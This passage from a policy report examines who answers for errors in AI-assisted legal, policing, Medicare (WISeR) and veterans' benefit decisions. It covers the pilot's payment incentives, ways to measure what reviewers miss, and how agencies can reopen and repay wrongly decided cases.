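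Printing the cases is a good rule, because nobody can print a case that doesn't exist, and a false quotation is easy to spot when checked against the printed page. It would have helped less with Wingate's order, where many of the mistakes concerned the parties and the facts. To catch those, the second clerk has to compare the draft with the court record. The written ban removes an excuse, but the intern had already ignored the verbal ban.

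In both cases, staff posted a draft that had not gone through the judge's existing review process, and none of these measures deals directly with that failure. A filing system that accepts only the approved version of an order, as described earlier for benefit letters, would have been a more direct remedy than another reviewer.

Wingate clearly accepted responsibility, writing that it was his job to ensure the accuracy of the cases in his orders. He also wrote that he had taken "appropriate action" over the clerk's conduct, but he did not say who had posted the draft or whether he had read it. Neals blamed an intern's use of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). The intern had done the research badly, but interns do not normally decide when a federal court publishes an opinion.

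### Blaming the nearest person, or nobody

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this kind of risk. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the automated system and the organisation that chose it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators took much of the blame, although a control room light had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

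A caseworker who signs hundreds of software-drafted refusals is in much the same position. Laws that require human review can make this worse if they place duties on the reviewer without addressing the workload. Arizona now requires medical directors at health insurers to use independent judgment on refusals and not to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation, according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026). The duty is sensible, but the insurer decides how many cases the director has to review.

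Sharing responsibility, however, may leave nobody answerable. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. After the Birmingham football ban, the police and crime commissioner held the safety group accountable, while the council's leader pointed to the police. Organisations also have a reason to prefer the phrase "systemic failings", because it puts no particular manager's job at risk.

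Naming a person for each responsibility helps with both worries, provided that the organisation doesn't treat blame as a fixed amount to divide. Proving that the caseworker made a false declaration would not excuse a director who ignored a faulty archive search.

The British police watchdog, the IOPC, is trying to trace responsibility in roughly this way. On 26 August 2026 it announced that it had notified five people that it was investigating their conduct over the Birmingham match. These are allegations, and the IOPC stressed that a notice does not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings.

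The most junior of the five appears to be a staff member who researched intelligence for the match. This person allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. A senior officer who played a lead role in compiling the briefing allegedly failed to ensure its accuracy and may have misrepresented some of the information. Craig Guildford, the chief constable at the time, may have overseen the document and failed to ensure that it received proper scrutiny. The IOPC sees an indication of possible gross misconduct by all three. It is also investigating two other senior officers for possible misconduct, one in connection with running the operation and the other with overseeing the briefing.

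The allegations against each person concern that person's own job. The researcher may have to answer for the search, but not for the chief constable's failure to ask where a surprising claim came from. If the inquiry had examined only the researcher, it would have made the researcher a clear example of a moral crumple zone.

Still, none of the announced allegations concerns whoever decided which AI tools staff could use or what training they received. The IOPC is examining individual conduct, so this may reflect its remit more than its view of the force. The investigators also need to get the order of events right, because it affects how much any of the five has to answer for. The IOPC says the briefing of 24 October "underpinned" the ban, but the safety group had first advised a ban eight days earlier.

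### WISeR, where refusals earn money

A reviewer's decision is harder to trust when the reviewer's employer earns more from one answer than from the other. Medicare has been testing such an arrangement since 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, through a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Unlike the private plans discussed earlier, the pilot applies to traditional Medicare, in which doctors have seldom needed permission before treating someone.

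The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, assigned each state to one technology company. A doctor can ask the company for approval before giving a treatment such as a steroid injection in the spine. If the doctor treats the patient without asking, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. The companies use AI and similar tools. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires a clinician to conduct a medical review and confirm every refusal, but it sets no minimum time for that review.

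According to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, Medicare's ordinary contractors are paid what their reviews cost, while WISeR companies receive a share of the spending they avert. WISeR companies therefore earn nothing when they approve a request.

CMS bases the company's payment on the average amount Medicare pays for the treatment in that area. It subtracts a discount for claims that contractors would have refused anyway, takes 25% of what is left, and adjusts the result for quality. A company that earns at least 85% of its quality points gets the full amount, one with 60% to 84% gets 95% of it, and one below 60% still gets 90%.

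The company earns nothing if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and gets approval, and it must repay CMS if someone later wins an appeal. But no one can appeal until the doctor has provided the treatment and Medicare has refused the claim, so a patient who gives up after the first refusal and never has the treatment has nothing to appeal.

Here is an invented example. Medicare pays an average of $2,000 for a procedure, and the discount is 10%, which leaves $1,800. A refusal that stands therefore earns the company $450, or $405 with the worst quality score. Suppose that refusing costs the company $50 more than approving, because a clinician has to look at the request, and that each resubmission costs another $60. Suppose too that every wrongly refused patient whose doctor resubmits in time gets approval. If *s* is the share of wrongful refusals that doctors resubmit, the average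 gain from one more wrongful refusal, at full payment, is:

450 × (1 − *s*) − 50 − 60*s* = 400 − 510*s* dollars

| Share resubmitted and approved | Gain at full payment | Gain with the 10% quality cut |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $298 | $262 |
| 50% | $145 | About $123 |
| 80% | −$8 | −$17 |

An extra wrongful refusal is profitable unless doctors get about 78% of such refusals reversed. The quality cut lowers that threshold only to about 76%. In the private-plan study, patients and providers appealed only 18% of nursing-care refusals. The share challenged here may be much higher, because resubmitting a form is easier than appealing.

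The quality cut is stronger than the table suggests, because it applies to all of the company's payments. Suppose the company makes 1,000 sound refusals a quarter, worth $450,000, and extra wrongful refusals lower its score from the top band to the middle. It loses 5%, or $22,500. If half of the wrongful refusals are reversed, the company needs about 170 wrongful refusals to recover that loss. Any more are profitable until the score falls into the bottom band, after which the multiplier can't fall any further.

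The example leaves out the government's other powers, which could matter more than the formula. It also doesn't show that any company refuses people on purpose. The incentive could lead to wrongful refusals without anyone intending them, for example if a company fixes a fault within a day when it causes wrongful approvals but takes two months when it causes wrongful refusals.

EFF, a digital-rights group, sued for WISeR's records in March 2026 and has since released them in batches. According to the records, two companies alone refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, which covers Washington, refused more requests than it approved. CMS expects an answer within three days, but one request went unanswered for 83 days. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying over delayed procedures.

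Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. It told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions. New Jersey's company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. Arizona's had not sent any decision letters to doctors or patients, CMS had learned, which makes it hard for anybody to challenge a refusal. (Newsweek, which published the article, declares that its staff used an AI assistant to produce it, but not for which parts.)

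The companies mostly blamed a rushed start. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the Ohio company, had warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. CMS kept to the date, and Innovaccer said it would have to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. This exchange would help an auditor see that Innovaccer answers for the unfinished software and CMS for starting the programme despite the warning.

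The refusal figures are stronger evidence of delay than of wrongful refusals. CMS chose these services because it thought doctors overused them, so some of the refusals might be justified. Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. Delay alone can still do harm. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes an Oklahoma rancher who spent ten hours on the road to get a spinal injection he had received every quarter for years.

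**The government's defence.** CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists the clinician's review, regular audits, unlimited resubmissions and the loss of payment after a successful appeal. CMS can also remove a company from the programme or withhold its money, and it threatened to withhold Innovaccer's. CMS argues that companies have a reason to decide correctly the first time because they bear the cost of every resubmission. In the example above, that cost is $60 against a possible $450. According to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS Innovation Center, expected approval rates to differ at first from those of private plans.

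CMS also promises to pay only once per patient for a given service. But under its guide, a request made more than 120 days after the first decision counts as new for payment purposes. A second refusal could then apparently earn a second payment, and an approval at that stage would not cancel the first payment.

The audits are the most promising safeguard, and CMS could make fuller use of their results. If an audit of randomly chosen refusals found that 10% were wrong, CMS could withhold payment for 10% of all the company's refusals. On average, a wrongful refusal would then earn the company nothing and still cost $50. Paying a flat fee for each review, whatever its result, would remove any reward for refusing, but it would reward companies for hurrying.

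WISeR was still running in early December 2026, and CMS plans to continue it until the end of 2031. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that the agency postponed two of the planned services in April. In May GAO found that CMS should have sent the programme's founding notice to Congress before it took effect, though the health department had argued that the notice was only guidance. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal, and a House committee's bill to defund the programme stalled. According to Hanson, the temporary funding law that left WISeR in place expires on 11 December, which gives opponents another chance to stop the programme.

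### Who each sanction reaches

Organisations and courts can respond to an error in at least four ways, and these put the cost on different people:

| Sanction | Who bears it | Recent example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline | An employee | The police notices, more than nine months after the match | Doesn't reach suppliers, and has less force once someone has retired |
| Contract terms | A supplier | Deloitte's refund of about 22% of its fee | The money goes to the client |
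| Court sanctions | A lawyer or a party to the case | The Florida lawyer's referral to the state bar | Covers only work put before a court |
| Liability to the person harmed | The organisation or its supplier | Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, begun in 2023 | Slow, and the person has to know about the error and prove it |

Discipline is appropriate when someone had the time, information and authority to do the job and chose not to. It is a poor response to a caseload that nobody could manage. It also tends to be private, so other organisations learn little from it. Wingate's "appropriate action" could have been anything from a conversation to dismissal.

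Contract terms can work faster, because a client can withhold an invoice without waiting for a court. But the sum has to be large enough. Before signing, the client should compare what the supplier would gain from an extra error, as in the WISeR example, with what the contract would take away. A 5% cut may cost the supplier less here than hiring enough clinicians. The contract should also make the supplier pay for re-examining every case that the same fault may have affected, since that bill grows with the number of people harmed.

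Court sanctions are public, and a referral to a professional body can threaten a lawyer's right to practice, which matters more to the lawyer than a fee. But the withdrawn orders show the limits of these penalties. A judge can punish a lawyer for filing invented quotations, but when lawyers found such quotations in Judge Neals's opinion, they could do little more than write to him.

In the first three rows of the table, the person harmed by the error receives nothing. When a WISeR appeal succeeds, the company returns its payment to CMS, and Medicare pays the doctor. The formula provides no compensation for the patient who spent weeks in pain. Deloitte's refund likewise went to a government department, not to anyone whose benefits had stopped.

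Only liability to that person can fill the gap, but lawsuits are a bad way to enforce it when the sums are small. More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether software wrongly rejected him. A claimant who missed four weeks of benefit won't bring a case like that. The agency that issued the decision should therefore compensate the claimant directly and recover the money from its supplier afterwards, because the supplier may dispute its share for years and the claimant should not have to wait.

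### Whether amnesty finds more errors than punishment

Staff often know about errors long before reviewers do. A caseworker may realise on Thursday that Monday's refusals all relied on a summary nobody had checked. Saying nothing is the safest choice for the caseworker if reporting the error brings the same penalty as getting caught and random review would probably miss it.

Aviation offers an alternative. NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme for American pilots since 1976. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional breach if the pilot reports it within ten days, though the waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The scheme has collected well over a million reports, many of them about hazards that no inspector would have seen. But the number of reports doesn't show how many errors a stricter regime would have found or prevented, and there seems to be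 no direct comparison of the two approaches for AI-assisted work.

A calculation shows what such a comparison would have to measure. Suppose 100 caseworkers would each sign one machine-written refusal without reading it, and random review catches 6% of these. Under a punishment rule that deters nobody, no caseworkers report themselves and reviewers find six refusals. Under an amnesty, perhaps 30 caseworkers report themselves and reviewers find about four of the other 70 refusals, for a total of about 34.

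Now suppose that fear of punishment stops 40 of the 100 from signing unread refusals. Reviewers find about four of the remaining 60, and 56 go undetected. The amnesty found far more errors but left 66 undetected. An amnesty will nearly always find more errors, but it leaves fewer claimants with an undetected bad decision only if it uncovers more errors than punishment would have prevented.

Which effect is larger probably depends on why people make the error. A caseworker who skips the evidence because 60 files are waiting can't find more hours under threat, so punishment will mostly produce better concealment. A company that earns $450 from a refusal can change what it does, and is much more likely to if the threatened penalty exceeds $450. This supports amnesty for overworked staff and firm financial penalties for suppliers.

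The agency could waive discipline for anyone who reports an error within ten working days of noticing it, before an inquiry has begun, and identifies the cases affected. It would keep the ordinary penalties for people who stay silent and get caught. The waiver should not cover deliberate falsification or someone who keeps taking the same shortcut and reporting it every month. Managers need the same protection, or they will discourage reports that reflect badly on them. The waiver must never limit what the claimant is owed.

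Neither judge would have qualified for amnesty under these terms, because opposing lawyers found the errors first. Deloitte wouldn't have qualified either, because it told its client about the AI only after the press had exposed the false references. Accepting such late confessions would reward people for waiting to see whether anyone noticed.

Suppliers need their own version. A WISeR company that re-examines its old refusals and reverses a wrongful one loses $450, on top of what it paid a clinician to find the mistake. CMS could still take back the $450 but reimburse the clinician's time and exclude self-reported errors from the company's quality score. Looking for mistakes would then cost the company only the money it should never have received.

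## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

An amnesty reveals only the errors somebody has noticed. A reviewer who doesn't notice that a hospital letter is missing has nothing to report, so an agency has to test its reviewers to learn how much they miss. Many organisations rely instead on the override rate, the share of cases in which reviewers change the software's answer, because the case system can count it automatically. But a low rate may mean that the software is good or that the reviewers are barely looking.

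Here are two invented offices whose reviewers each check 1,000 refusals and override 20 of them, correctly every time:

| | Wrong refusals | Overridden | Left standing | Override rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 100% |
| Office B | 100 | 20 | 80 | 2% | 20% |

To tell the offices apart, a manager needs to know how many of the refusals that reviewers passed were wrong. If an experienced colleague decided a random 100 of the passed refusals from each office again, they would find about eight wrong ones in Office B and none in Office A. That colleague will also make mistakes, so the agency needs a way to estimate the errors that nobody found.

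### Planting known errors

Suppose an agency plants 50 errors in the review queue over three months and reviewers catch 35, a sensitivity of about 70%. In the same period, they also find 42 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones, the queue contained about 60 real errors (42 ÷ 0.7), and reviewers missed about 18.

Fifty seeds give only a rough estimate. The true sensitivity could easily be anywhere from 56% to 81%, which puts the number of live errors between about 52 and 75. With 200 seeds and the same catch rate, the range for live errors would narrow to about 55 to 66. At 38 minutes a file, reviewing 50 seeds takes one reviewer about a week.

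A more serious problem is that the seeds may be easier to spot than live errors. Suppose 25 of the 50 seeds were wrong dates, of which reviewers caught 24, and 25 were missing documents, of which they caught 11. The average is still 70%. But if all 42 live errors that reviewers caught were missing documents, the catch rate to use is 11 out of 25, or 44%, which gives a total of about 95 live errors. The agency should report sensitivity separately for each type of error.

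The best seeded test cases are copies of old cases in which the agency found an error late, because invented errors tend to be ones that people already think to check for. Staff can restore the old file to its original state and change the name. Some seeded cases should test whether reviewers catch attribution errors, such as a draft with a "no AI used" declaration that its provenance record contradicts.

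Reviewers should know that the queue contains seeded files, but only someone outside their unit should know which ones. The case system must also stop any seeded letter or payment from going out.

### Comparing two reviewers

Double review needs no invented cases. Two reviewers examine the same files without seeing each other's notes. The first finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, with 20 in common. The second reviewer therefore found half of the first reviewer's 40. If the second also found half of all the errors, there must be 60. As a formula, that is 40 × 30 ÷ 20. Between them they found 50 different errors, so they missed about 10. (Ecologists count fish this way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next.)

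The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is equally likely to find an error whether or not the first reviewer found it. In practice, both tend to find the obvious errors and miss the obscure ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If 20 more files lacked a letter whose absence neither reviewer could notice, there would be 80 errors, of which the two reviewers missed 30. Their counts would still be 40, 30 and 20, so the formula would still give 60.

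To make the two reviewers less likely to miss the same errors, the agency can have the second work differently, perhaps by phoning the claimant before opening the file. It shouldn't give them different specialities, such as dates and medical evidence, because they would then catch few of the same errors and the estimate would be too high.

Two reviewers can disagree without either making an error. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has acknowledged that equally competent staff could often reach different decisions on the same evidence, according to GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002). A third person should decide which findings are errors before anyone does the calculation.

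### Correcting for reviewers' own mistakes

When reviewers judge 12% of a random sample of refusals to be wrong, that figure leaves out the wrong refusals they missed and includes some sound ones they flagged. An agency that has measured both faults can correct for them:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate. If reviewers flag 12% of refusals as wrong, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 98%, the true rate of wrong refusals is (0.12 − 0.02) ÷ (0.70 − 0.02), or about 15%. In 1,000 refusals, about 147 would be wrong. Reviewers would find 103 of those and wrongly flag 17 of the 853 sound ones, for a total of 120, which matches the observed 12%.

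The correction can be large. In the earlier nursing-care example, reviewers judged 30% of the sampled refusals wrong, for an estimate of about 5,000 wrong refusals in 12,000. If those reviewers had the same sensitivity and specificity, the true rate in the sample would be about 41%, and that estimate would rise to about 6,100.

The formula is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. An agency that plants 50 sound cases and sees reviewers flag one might put the rate at 2%, but the true rate could be as high as 10%. At 10%, the corrected figure falls from 15% to about 3%. To reduce this uncertainty, the agency can plant several hundred sound cases or have a panel confirm every flagged case before counting it. A panel is usually cheaper, and once it has removed the wrong flags, the figure only needs correcting for missed errors.

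### Veterans' disability claims

VA paid more than $195 billion in disability compensation in the 2025 fiscal year. Its staff use a tool called Automated Decision Support, which searches a veteran's file and federal records, then compiles a summary sheet for the person deciding the claim. The tool now covers more than 170 of VA's diagnostic codes, according to The War Horse, a newsroom that reports on the military.

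Margarita Devlin, a senior benefits official, told a House committee in April 2026 that the tool "does not make any decisions and will not deny a claim". She said the average claim took 81 days, down from 141 in January 2025, and that accuracy was above 94%, its highest in two years. Representative Tim Kennedy pointed out that the 94% figure was for individual issues, such as a bad knee or hearing loss, and that only 83.31% of whole claims were free of error (Government Executive, *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing*). The War Horse later reported accuracy of about 94% for issues, against a target of 98%, and about 84% for whole claims.

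Both figures can be right. If a claim contains three issues, and each has an independent 94% chance of being decided correctly, the chance that all three are correct is 0.94³, or about 83%. With ten issues it is only 54%, so people with the most complicated claims are the most likely to get a faulty decision. If errors cluster in the same claims, the chances of a fully correct decision are higher than this.

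Sandra Flint, another VA official, defended counting by issue because it gives more detail than counting by claim, where one mistake makes the whole claim count as wrong. Managers therefore have good reason to use the issue score when looking for the source of errors. But a veteran receives a decision on the whole claim, so VA should publish both scores with equal prominence.

The definition of an error matters even more. Lisa Van Haeren, who directs evaluations and audits for VA's inspector general, says that benefits staff check their own work against a limited checklist, while auditors look for any departure from policy or law. "We find a higher error rate," she told NOTUS for its article *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes*.

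The error rate of a separate VA system, which automates decisions on death benefits, could be about 2% or nearly 100%, depending on whether a defective letter counts as an error. In VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), the inspector general found legal errors in at least 2% of automated decisions. But Thomas (2026), chief scientist of GAO, Congress's audit office, testified in *VA Disability Benefits* that almost all the decisions and letters had some legal or procedural problem, especially in what they told claimants. VA's own quality staff agreed with the auditors on the errors they identified.

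The death-benefit review also qualifies VA's assurance that people make the decisions, because software processed some of these claims from beginning to end. VA OIG found that the quality review of these automated claims was less rigorous than that of traditional claims.

### Whether the tool causes the errors

VA's accuracy scores don't separate out the claims in which the summary sheet was wrong. The most direct evidence of how staff handle those claims is several years old. VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) examined two batches of 30 summary sheets for high blood pressure claims and found 28 of the 60 deficient (37% of the first batch and 57% of the second). Inaccurate sheets led staff to wrong decisions in at least 16 of the 60 claims.

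Staff therefore kept a deficient sheet from producing a wrong decision in at most 12 of 28 cases, or 43%. The true rate may be lower, since some of the faults may not have affected the result. The sample was small and covered one condition and an early version of the tool. VA says it has since made multiple improvements, and the inspector general signed off on its progress in December 2025.

More recent evidence comes mainly from people who use the tool. Jason Anderson, a former VA claims rater who left in May 2025, told The War Horse that the tool was "really hit or miss". It sped up his work, but he often had to find what it had missed. In July 2026 a member of Congress relayed similar complaints from employees about VA's claims technology (Robles 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). In November, VA employees told Hogan that the tool makes mistakes that can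 cause errors and delay or deny benefits (Hogan 2026, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*).

These accounts are good evidence that the tool still makes mistakes, but much weaker evidence of how many wrong decisions follow, because employees can't count the errors they missed. According to NOTUS, VA's own figures show that the share of claims without an error rose from about 79% in 2024 to about 83%, although some lawyers and veterans' groups question how VA measures it.

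Other causes could explain much of the error rate. Accuracy by issue was close to 97% in spring 2022, fell to 90% and then recovered to 94%. Over the same years, VA extended the tool to more conditions, hired more than 10,000 claims processors who needed training, applied a complicated new law on toxic exposure and required overtime. Employees told NOTUS that they rush through files because they can lose their jobs for missing a production target. VA denied 35% of claims in the 2024 fiscal year and 39% in the last quarter of 2025, but the increase could reflect weaker claims as well as hurried decisions.

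In the GAO testimony, Thomas warned that a lack of transparency in AI could make errors harder to detect. He also reported that VA had not yet fully implemented 15 of the 43 recommendations GAO had made on disability compensation since 2021. He did not estimate how many errors the tool causes, and his strongest warnings concern generative AI, which VA is exploring for further automation.

The tool caused wrong decisions in 2023, but its share of today's errors is unknown. VA could measure this by withholding the summary sheet from a random group of claims, then having experienced staff decide all the claims again without knowing which ones had a sheet. With about 2,500 claims in each group, VA could probably detect a difference of three percentage points in error rates.

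Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluation as Due Process* that agencies have a legal duty to evaluate such systems and should test staff and software together. One of their examples is a Michigan system that accused nearly 40,000 benefit applicants of fraud and was wrong about 93% of the time.

### Quality review at the appeals board

Random checks by expert lawyers can run for years without improving decisions, as VA's appeals system shows. A veteran who disagrees with VA can appeal to its Board of Veterans' Appeals, and from there to an independent court. The board reported 94% accuracy for 2018, when it decided 62% more cases than the year before, according to *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, a SIEPR article by two of the researchers who studied the board.

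The accuracy rate came from a quality review programme. The board picked about 5% of its judges' draft decisions at random, and a team of full-time lawyers read them. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the veteran received it.

The lawyers read a random selection of drafts, so any benefit of review should have appeared as a difference between those decisions and the rest. In *Quality review of mass adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) compared the two groups using nearly 600,000 cases and found that review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court reversed the board. One of the researchers, David Ames, had run the board's review office.

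When veterans appealed decisions that the lawyers had passed as error-free, the court reversed them or sent them back about three-quarters of the time. Like the insurers' overturn rates, that figure covers only appealed decisions, so it isn't the error rate for all passed decisions. A returned case also doesn't always mean that VA owed the veteran money. In GAO testimony, *VA Disability Benefits*, Curda (2023) reported that about three-quarters of the reasons for returning cases concerned an inadequate explanation. Board officials complained that "inadequate" is subjective, and that parties often agree to return a case without a judge examining it.

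A fairer test compares how the lawyers and the court judged the same decisions. The lawyers found defective reasoning only one-sixth as often as the court did, a sensitivity of about 17% by the court's standard. If that sensitivity held for every kind of error and every decision, and the lawyers never flagged a sound decision, the board's 6% error rate for 2018 would become about 36%. Those are big assumptions, and the comparison covers only appealed cases, but the calculation shows how far a lenient check can understate the error rate.

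This low sensitivity also helps explain why the programme achieved so little. If the lawyers flagged 6% of the drafts they read, even perfect corrections would have left the other 94% unchanged.

The board had chosen a lenient standard. Its lawyers told judges only about errors they considered "undebatable", and by the time of Curda's testimony, most of the team, as well as its chief, had to agree before a judge received feedback. Judges could ignore the feedback, and the board didn't check whether they had corrected anything. Officials defended the standard as respect for judges' discretion, which is a reasonable argument for limiting what reviewers can tell a judge to change but doesn't justify calling the result an accuracy rate.

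Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design. Every error the lawyers reported lowered a score that the board used to reassure Congress. In the companion article *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues write that the programme gave overseers "the appearance of accuracy".

In December 2024 the board adopted a procedure that changed some of this. It now calls the score a "quality assurance rate", a second official certifies the calculation, and judges have ten days to say whether they will correct an error (GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), with later updates). But the new "compliance rate" counts judges who say they have made or will make a correction, so it still relies on their word. As of March 2025 the board had not fully analysed why its most common errors occur. It also rejected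 GAO's recommendation to study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently, arguing that judges should be independent, although such a study would not force any judge to change a decision.

More recently the board has raised its lawyers' quotas. In a survey commissioned by their union, 93% of respondents said they no longer had time for a completely fresh review of an appeal. The union opposes the quotas, so the figure deserves some caution. One lawyer told NOTUS that colleagues now return a case to the regional office after finding the first mistake, without looking for others. An agency can test for this habit by planting two errors in the same file.

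### A short set of measures

An agency can cover attribution and exclusion errors with six measures, provided that it also watches how people might improve each figure without improving decisions:

| Measure | What it shows | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals in a random sample, corrected for reviewers' mistakes | Exclusion errors | Use a narrow checklist, or record refusals as withdrawals |
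| Wrong approvals in a random sample | Inclusion errors | Refuse every doubtful claim |
| False declarations in a random sample of documents | Attribution errors | Declare AI use on everything, or use tools that leave no record |
| Share of seeded errors caught, by type | What reviewers miss | Plant easy errors, or leak the list |
| Share of planted sound cases flagged | Needless challenges | Plant only obviously sound cases |
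| Share of known errors put right within 28 days | Whether finding errors helps anyone | Count promises to correct them |

Some of these measures are useful only in pairs. A reviewer who flags every file catches all the seeded errors, so the agency needs to report wrong flags alongside errors caught. It also needs to report wrong refusals alongside wrong approvals. An inspector general's review of disability decisions about painful scars found at least one error in each of 17,900 cases, and some of these errors led to overpayments (Barrett (2026), in *Errors in disability cases for ‘painful scars’ resulted in overpayment*). A measure of wrong refusals alone would have missed those overpayments.

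Appeal results cannot replace the sample, because factors such as detention can affect whether an immigrant appeals, as Ho, Marcus and Ray point out in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021). Backlogs are even easier to misread. VA employees told NOTUS that the clock on a case restarts when a veteran appeals a refusal, so a wrong refusal can make the backlog look smaller.

Staff also have reason to dispute errors that count against them. VA OIG's *Deficiencies in the Quality Review Team Program* (2020) examined cases where VA claims processors challenged errors that reviewers had recorded in their work. VA had wrongly withdrawn some of these errors, which made the employees' scores inaccurate. Someone outside the employee's line of management should settle such disputes, and the agency should publish the number of errors before and after disputes are settled.

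Individual scores are weak evidence because VA checks only three to five random claims from each rater every month. At four a month, a rater who gets 84% of claims right could score from about 74% to 94% over a year by chance. Managers can use such a score to decide whose work to look at more closely, but it is too imprecise to justify a bonus or a dismissal.

The people who calculate the agency's score should not depend on it for their budget or promotion. Each year an outside auditor should re-examine a random sample of files that the quality team passed, using the full rules instead of the team's checklist. If the auditor finds errors in 10 of 100 passed files, the agency should publish that figure beside its own score and change the checklist.

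## Correcting an error and reopening earlier decisions

An agency can pay a wrongly refused claimant within days of finding the mistake. Other people refused for the same reason will stay unpaid unless the agency looks for them, because most of them won't have appealed. After confirming an error, the agency should:

1. Stop the same fault from harming anyone else.
2. Put the person back where they would have been without the error.
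3. Find the cause.
4. Search for everyone the same cause may have affected.
5. Reopen their cases without waiting for appeals.
6. Tell them what happened.
7. Check that the repair works.

Stopping the harm and paying the claimant come before finding the cause, because an investigation can take months.

### From one refusal to 1,200 files

In the hypothetical disability claim, a reviewer found the hospital letter under the claimant's former surname and awarded the walking part of the benefit. The agency now sends a reviewer every new refusal of someone with a former name on record, about 150 a week. It pays the claimant from the date of the original claim and asks about other losses the delay caused, such as interest on money borrowed for rent, which back pay won't cover.

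To find the cause, a technician repeats the archive search that missed the letter, changing one detail at a time. The search finds the letter under the claimant's old surname but not the new one. An update eight weeks earlier had changed the system to match letters to claimants by surname and date of birth instead of patient number. The technician needs to be this specific because a description like "a data problem" is too vague to use in searching the database for other people affected.

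A search for refused claimants with a recorded former name returns 1,200 files from the eight weeks since the update. It misses anyone whose former name the agency never recorded, so the technician should also look for archived letters that carry a refused claimant's patient number but never reached the claimant's file. Checking a random sample of the other 78,800 or so refusals would be a poor substitute for this second search, because even if reviewers found no missing letters in 300 files, the fault could still have affected nearly 800 people (1%).

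The technician then runs the repaired search on the 1,200 files and finds missing letters for 800. With the archive search already done, each of these takes a reviewer 45 minutes, so the ten reviewers need two weeks if they do nothing else:

| Files | Number | When | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter found; claimant may lose their home, has no income or is gravely ill | 80 | Day 1 | Phones, and makes an interim payment if the review can't finish that day |
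| Letter found; other claimants still without the benefit | 600 | Days 2 to 9 | Reviews the oldest refusals first |
| Letter found; claimant has since won the benefit | 120 | Days 9 and 10 | Works out the back pay |
| No missing letter found | 400 | After that | Asks whether other evidence is missing, and reviews any who say yes and a random 60 |

If the reviewers keep half their time for current refusals, the 800 files take four weeks, but the 80 most urgent take only two days. Ranking by the amount owed would be easier, but someone owed a large sum may be able to wait longer than someone who can't pay this week's rent.

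The agency probably doesn't know who is about to lose a home. On the first morning it should text all 800 people to ask whether waiting two weeks would put their home, heating or medical treatment at risk. Some won't reply, so staff should also check the files for signs such as a letter about rent arrears. A fuller letter can follow:

> On 3 September we refused your disability claim because we thought we had no medical evidence. In fact we held a letter from your hospital under your former name, but our software did not find it. We are sorry. We are now deciding your claim again, and you do not need to appeal or send us anything. We will phone you by 30 October. If we owe you money, we will explain how we worked out the amount. If you cannot wait that long, call us today.

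Some of these people will have missed the appeal deadline. The agency should use whatever legal power it has to revise its own decisions, and if the law limits back pay, it will also need a compensation scheme.

Someone who didn't write the repair should check it by rerunning the original claim and then trying invented claimants with former, hyphenated and misspelt names. They should also check that the search doesn't match too loosely, which could put a stranger's letter in the file. Reviewers can stop checking every refusal of someone with a former name once they find no more missing letters in a few weeks of real refusals.

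### Michigan's ten-year repayment

In Michigan, people had to sue over false fraud findings. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state unemployment agency's software, MiDAS, flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state later re-examined 22,427 of them and found that 20,965 were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The well-known 93% error rate comes from this review. It doesn't cover the other 31,000 or so cases, and InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* describes it as the rate for findings that no person had reviewed. MiDAS also searched old claims, some from 2007, so people had to defend themselves over events from years before.

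The agency promised to review the remaining cases and later said it would refund $20.8 million, according to MIRS News Service. Some of those accused sued in 2015 over the seizure of their wages and tax refunds, but the state did not announce a $20 million settlement until seven years later (State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022)).

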